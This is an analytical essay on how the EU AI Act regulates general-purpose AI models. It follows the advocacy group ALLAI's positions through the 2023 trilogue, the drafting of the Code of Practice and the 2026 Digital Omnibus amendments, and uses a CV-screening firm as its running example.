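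The survey makes it hard to argue that developers can do nothing useful before they know how customers will use a model. But it gathered expert opinion and did not test the measures, and a technically feasible measure can still be too expensive for a small developer. The measures also addressed systemic risks and were not the Act's high-risk requirements, so the survey cannot show that a language model's developer could satisfy the rules on data or transparency for a CV-screening tool.

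The European AI Forum's counter-proposal came from companies that would have had to follow it. They accepted that developers could document how they chose their data, who gave human feedback during training and how the model performed in tests. They also wanted downstream companies to receive risk information about closed models. DOT Europe, too, wanted the Act to set up a formal mechanism for sharing information about models' capabilities and limits. By late 2023, there was little disagreement that downstream companies needed help from developers. The remaining questions were how much of the work developers had to do themselves and whether the law would require it.

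A practical trial would be more informative here than another survey. A developer and a small firm could test one CV-screening tool against each high-risk requirement and record what only the developer could provide, what only the firm could provide and what neither could provide. The items neither could provide would determine how much developers of general-purpose AI could still sell under ALLAI's proposal.

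### Whose innovation would suffer?

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), signed by more than 30 representatives of industry associations, warned lawmakers on 23 November not to regulate new European companies "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". Only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75%, and barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU. The signatories supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency.

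Citing Commission data, they also wrote that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 on compliance to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. That is a serious expense for such a company, but the figure is for an AI product. It does not show what Parliament's rules would have cost a developer of foundation models, or how much a small firm would have saved under lighter rules.

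The figure could also support the other side, because if a hiring-tool company has to spend this much, it would benefit from a developer that had already tested and documented the model. Bareis argued that the three-country proposal shifted compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. According to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, also wanted the Act to regulate foundation models. European start-ups did not all have the same interest, because a few, such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, sold models, while many more companies bought them.

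But upstream duties do not automatically reduce downstream costs. A developer can pass its expenses on in its prices, and a firm that adapts a model still has to test the result. To judge the net effect, one would need the developer's own costs and the compliance costs of the same downstream products with and without duties on the developer. One would also need separate figures for smaller developers, because a fixed cost that hardly affects Google could be a large part of a start-up's budget.

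The compromise of 28 November protected start-ups only partly. Its computation threshold targeted very large models, but a small company's model would also have been presumed to fall under the stricter duties once it was available to 10,000 European business users.

### ALLAI and the other opponents of an exemption

ALLAI shared its main conclusion with several organisations but differed from them on how to regulate developers. In spring 2023, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief with more than 50 signatories against exempting general-purpose AI. The signatories wanted regulation throughout the product cycle and said developers should not be able to use standard legal disclaimers to avoid responsibility. Mozilla's Gahntz, a lead author of the AI Now brief, repeated the point about disclaimers in August, so his statement and the brief were not entirely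 independent. Muller's brief had not discussed disclaimers.

The AI Now brief also recommended the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI, because AI Now did not want the Act to apply only to chatbots. Muller, worried about legal uncertainty, had criticised the same definition for covering almost all current AI.

Mozilla asked for a framework tailored to foundation models, and the Future of Life Institute defended the documentation duties in Parliament's text. ALLAI relied more on the existing high-risk requirements. The Institute was more concerned than ALLAI with dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make malware, weapons or pathogens. It wanted compulsory internal and external testing of models, which addresses these dangers more directly than a criterion based on the Annex III list of uses.

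ALLAI's own contributions during the trilogue addressed the problem only indirectly. In July, its *AIA Trilogue Topics* opposed proposals from both Parliament and the Council to let some Annex III systems escape high-risk status. The Council wanted to leave out systems whose output was purely "accessory" to a decision. ALLAI's counterexample was the fraud-prediction system in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which some had described as merely an accessory to wider failures at the tax authority. A narrower high-risk list would also have affected general-purpose AI, because fewer foreseeable uses would have brought a general-purpose system under ALLAI's test.

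Parliament had proposed exempting open-source AI components unless they formed part of certain regulated systems or practices, but the exemption did not cover foundation models. In September, Muller and Rebrean objected in *AIA Trilogue Topics* that nobody had clearly defined an open-source AI component, so companies could claim the label to avoid the law. They also warned that an exempt dataset might be unrepresentative and cause discrimination once someone used it in a high-risk system. They doubted the economic benefit too, since making a non-compliant component fit for high-risk use would take a great deal of work.

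They did not rule out exemptions entirely, but asked for a strict definition, a separate look at each obligation and a way to intervene if risks became too great. They also accepted that some obligations might apply in an adapted form. This was more flexible than Muller's spring brief, in which she saw no case for adapting the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. At a minimum, they wanted the Act's bans to apply to open-source components, and they wanted lawmakers to consider also applying Parliament's general principles for AI.

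Mozilla also favoured proportionate duties for open-source developers. In July, Open Future, an organisation that supports open access to knowledge, had joined Hugging Face, GitHub and others in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), which sought to balance safeguards with open development. Although it supported open source, it opposed the three governments in November, and Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) calls leaving foundation models without mandatory rules a "gross mistake".

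Muller took part in the Dutch National AI Debate, which BNR Radio broadcast live on 1 November, before the negotiations broke down. ALLAI's announcement, *Nationaal AI Debat* (2023), lists opportunities, dangers, regulation and innovation among the topics but does not record her arguments. There is no known statement by Muller or ALLAI on the French, German and Italian paper, and ALLAI's list of posts has no entry on it. Her spring papers conflict with the three governments' proposal, but they were written before it. After the December deal, ALLAI's *EU lawmakers reach deal on AI Act* welcomed the agreement as historic but did not mention foundation models.

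## What the law adopted and how far it matches ALLAI's demands

The December 2023 deal put binding duties on developers of GPAI models into the law itself and left codes of practice as a way to show compliance. It did not make those developers meet the high-risk requirements, which was ALLAI's main demand, but they must give information to the firms that build on their models.

### Duties for model developers

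In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must document the model, including its training and testing, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must give companies that plan to build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

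Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the figure in the November 2023 compromise. Having 10,000 business users would have been enough by itself under the compromise, but is now only one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model.

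According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

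### What this means for the CV-screening firm

The small firm that ranks job applicants with another company's language model sells a high-risk system under its own name, so it must meet all the high-risk requirements and assess the system's conformity. The model's developer has the duties in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if the model has systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* likewise separates the obligations of the system's provider from those of the model's provider. Training the model further on CVs would not automatically make the firm a model provider too, because not every modification creates a new model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

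The firm can demand help from the developer, because Article 25 requires the two to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply fully. The firm could use this to ask how the developer tested the model for bias, but the developer can protect its trade secrets. Article 53 does not oblige the developer to build in logging or human oversight. Under Muller's proposal, the developer would have had to meet those requirements itself. Under the Act, if the model makes compliance impossible, the firm has to withdraw its tool, while the developer can go on selling the model.

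The authorities are in a stronger position than the firm to get information about the model. Under Article 75, a national authority that cannot finish investigating the CV tool because it lacks this information can ask the AI Office for it. The Office can enforce access and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the model's developer had also built the CV tool, the AI Office would supervise both.

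The firm would be worse off with an open-source model. Article 53 would give it no right to documentation unless the model had systemic risk. It would still need a written agreement with the developer, because the open-source exception in Article 25 does not cover GPAI models. It is hard to see how this would work when thousands of firms can download a model without contacting its developer.

A different rule applies when a firm turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a recruitment tool. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk replaces the original provider as the system's provider under the Act. This is close to the Slovenian draft of 2021, except that the original provider must now cooperate and supply information. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Recital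 85 recognises that general-purpose systems may be high-risk by themselves or parts of other high-risk systems, but calls only for close cooperation from their providers.

The November 2023 compromise would have applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that an organisation could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. Article 75 of the adopted Act describes such systems in almost the same way but does not apply those requirements to them. Instead, it requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules.

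### Demands and results

| ALLAI's position | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| GPAI should not be exempt | All providers of GPAI models have duties, with fewer for open-source developers |
| A GPAI system is high-risk if high-risk use is reasonably foreseeable | Rejected: intended purpose remains the test |
| GPAI developers should meet the high-risk requirements | Only if their own system is high-risk |
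| Downstream firms should not have to manage alone | Developers must provide information, and since 2026 the law describes the help in more detail |
| The law should not define GPAI separately | The Act defines both GPAI models and GPAI systems |

The help for downstream firms is at most a partial success for ALLAI. Muller had welcomed similar duties in Parliament's Article 28b, but her brief argued that help alone would leave small firms dependent on the developer, as the CV-screening firm still is.

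The GPAI rules use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in their definition of systemic risk, which covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. But this definition concerns the effects of the most capable models, while ALLAI wanted to classify systems by their foreseeable uses. The phrase was already common in EU product law, so its appearance in the Act is not evidence that ALLAI influenced the text.

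ALLAI's warning about definitions has held up better than its proposal to drop them. Its September 2024 input on the Code of Practice pointed out that the Act defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality" without explaining how much is significant. A developer near the boundary could argue for whichever set of rules suited it. ALLAI no longer asked for the definition to be removed, but wanted the Code to clarify the boundary. The Commission addressed some of this in its July 2025 guidelines. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant of a model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test.

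There is little evidence that ALLAI influenced these provisions. The Future of Life Institute cited ALLAI in a May 2022 paper on general-purpose AI, but that was almost a year before Muller's brief appeared, so the citation is not evidence that the brief persuaded anyone. The Institute was also an advocacy group with no vote on the law. ALLAI's part in the Code of Practice is better documented.

### ALLAI's work on the Code

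Independent experts chosen by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code, with four working groups. Muller was an expert member and prepared her feedback on the first and third drafts with Alice Teilhard De Chardin, a junior associate at ALLAI.

At first, ALLAI used the Code to pursue its 2023 argument. It wrote that downstream firms could often meet the high-risk requirements only if the model itself allowed it, and asked the drafters to align the Code with those requirements. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) repeated this in December. ALLAI's analysis of the final Code does not assess whether the drafters aligned it with the high-risk requirements, and concentrates on the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

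The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* also raised the concern about downstream firms. It criticised the third draft of the code because documentation on risk management would go only to the AI Office, so firms building on a model would not see how its developer had made decisions about risk.

In its December feedback, ALLAI also asked for a longer list of systemic risks, including job losses, dependence on a few similar models and providers becoming "too big to fail". It wanted providers to first ask whether they should develop a system at all. ALLAI opposed simpler compliance for small companies, since a developer's small size does not make its model safer. This is consistent with Muller's earlier concern for small firms, because those firms were buying models, and few start-ups can afford to train one above the Act's threshold.

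In March 2025, the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice moved risks to fundamental rights to an optional list. The digital rights organisation CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing EU law did not deal with these risks adequately. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This matters because the law requires a systemic risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models, so a developer could argue that discrimination did not qualify if it were just as bad in small models. The research suggests that at least one form of discrimination can grow with scale, and a CV tool built on a large model could pass it on to job applicants.

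In June 2025, as companies lobbied against the nearly finished Code, Muller co-signed a letter urging Commission President von der Leyen to resist them. Muller compared developers who complain about rules to carmakers who complain about brakes, according to ALLAI's *Open Letter* on the Code.

### ALLAI's verdict on the final Code

Five weeks after the letter, ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* called the final Code "a broadly positive step forward". The Code no longer made fundamental rights optional, which ALLAI said addressed one of its longstanding concerns. CDT, appliedAI and a joint letter from civil society groups had all made the same objection, so it is unclear how much ALLAI contributed to the change. ALLAI also slightly overstates the change when it writes that risks to fundamental rights are no longer secondary. The Code singles out four risks for particular attention (chemical, biological,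 radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), and discrimination is not one of them.

ALLAI's most serious objection was that providers decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable. It considers all systemic risks unacceptable and wants any provider that releases a model despite one to show what public benefit justifies it. But the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them, and no developer can prove that a capable model will never help anyone commit a cyberattack. The law has to tolerate some risk if it is to allow these models at all. ALLAI had accepted this in September 2024, when it stressed the importance of setting risk thresholds and "tolerance levels". Its objection to providers setting these limits is much stronger, because a company that earns money from releasing a model has an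 obvious reason to set generous limits. The AI Office can step in, but it would be better placed to do so if it had set the limits itself.

The Code requires outside evaluators to test models unless a model is "similarly safe" to one already on the market or no suitable evaluator is available. ALLAI objected that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. That is true, although repeating a full evaluation after every minor update would use up the time of the few qualified evaluators. The exception for similar models would be easier to defend if someone other than the provider confirmed the similarity.

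ALLAI argued that better training methods would produce dangerous models below the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. It gave the example of a model trained with a tenth of that amount and then adapted to produce manipulative content. The Act addresses this concern by letting the Commission designate smaller models and change the threshold. A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk. How well the Act addresses ALLAI's concern depends on whether the Commission designates smaller models before one causes harm.

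ALLAI also wrongly attributed the threshold to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The threshold is in Article 51 of the Act, as ALLAI had correctly written ten months earlier. The mistake matters because the Commission can rewrite its guidelines at any time, but can change the Act's threshold only through a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block.

A second statement contradicts the rest of the analysis. ALLAI complains that the Code does not require "model-specific reporting before deployment", but explains earlier that providers must send the AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. The web summary by Muller and Teilhard De Chardin has "approval" in place of "reporting". "Approval" is probably the intended word, since providers do not have to wait for permission to release a model.

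Finally, ALLAI objected that the drafters held closed workshops with model providers near the end and largely wrote existing company policies, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, into the Code. The AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stresses that independent chairs wrote the text with hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society. That number does not show whose comments shaped the text, and ALLAI's complaint was about the final stage. Still, the return of fundamental rights to the Code suggests that criticism from outside industry had some effect. Settling the matter would require comparing the last drafts with each side's written comments.

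### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, fine them and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice".

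It is less clear how far these powers extend to models that a developer uses only internally. In its 2025 analysis, ALLAI warned that such models could still cause harm outside the organisation, for example through leaks or misuse by insiders. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, but Article 55 covers risks from the development of models with systemic risk.

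Lawmakers amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify it. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposed timetable would delay the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Parliament's research service confirmed in October that the amended Act would take full effect in 2028. On this timetable, a CV-screening firm has another year before it must comply.

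In March 2026, ALLAI joined the testing companies TÜV and Dekra, AlgorithmWatch and others in opposing an Omnibus proposal to move products such as toys and medical devices to a part of the Act under which each sector needs its own AI rules. ALLAI's *Open Letter* warned of gaps in protection and legal fragmentation. The amended Act still applies its high-risk rules directly to some regulated products, so lawmakers did not adopt the move in full.

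Muller criticised the Omnibus again in June, when the Commission appointed her to the AI Act Advisory Forum. "This is the worst time to loosen the reins", she said in an ALLAI press release (2026). The Forum advises on standards and implementation but does not make decisions. Dantas, who also sits on the Forum, says it has about 180 members, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

However, the Omnibus strengthened the rules that help firms building on GPAI. The amended Article 25 lists AI models among the supplies that require a written agreement. When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider's help must now include, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is closer to what Muller wanted for small firms than the 2024 text was.

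### When a general-purpose system counts as high-risk

The Commission may also interpret the high-risk requirements as covering some general-purpose systems. It published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*. Under the draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider genuinely excludes high-risk uses. The law firm Freshfields notes that the provider has to describe the intended use in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

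This would restore part of the clause abandoned in November 2023 and come close to ALLAI's result for many chatbots, but the draft's test still differs from ALLAI's. Under the draft, a chatbot consistently marketed for translation alone could stay out of the high-risk class, even if its provider could foresee that some recruiters would use it to rank applicants. Under ALLAI's test, the chatbot would probably have been classed as high-risk.

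The guidelines are not binding, and they would barely help the CV-screening firm, because they cover how to classify systems and the firm buys access to a model. They would matter more to an employer that pastes CVs into a general office assistant. If the assistant's provider had advertised it for any task and done nothing to prevent this use, the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements itself.
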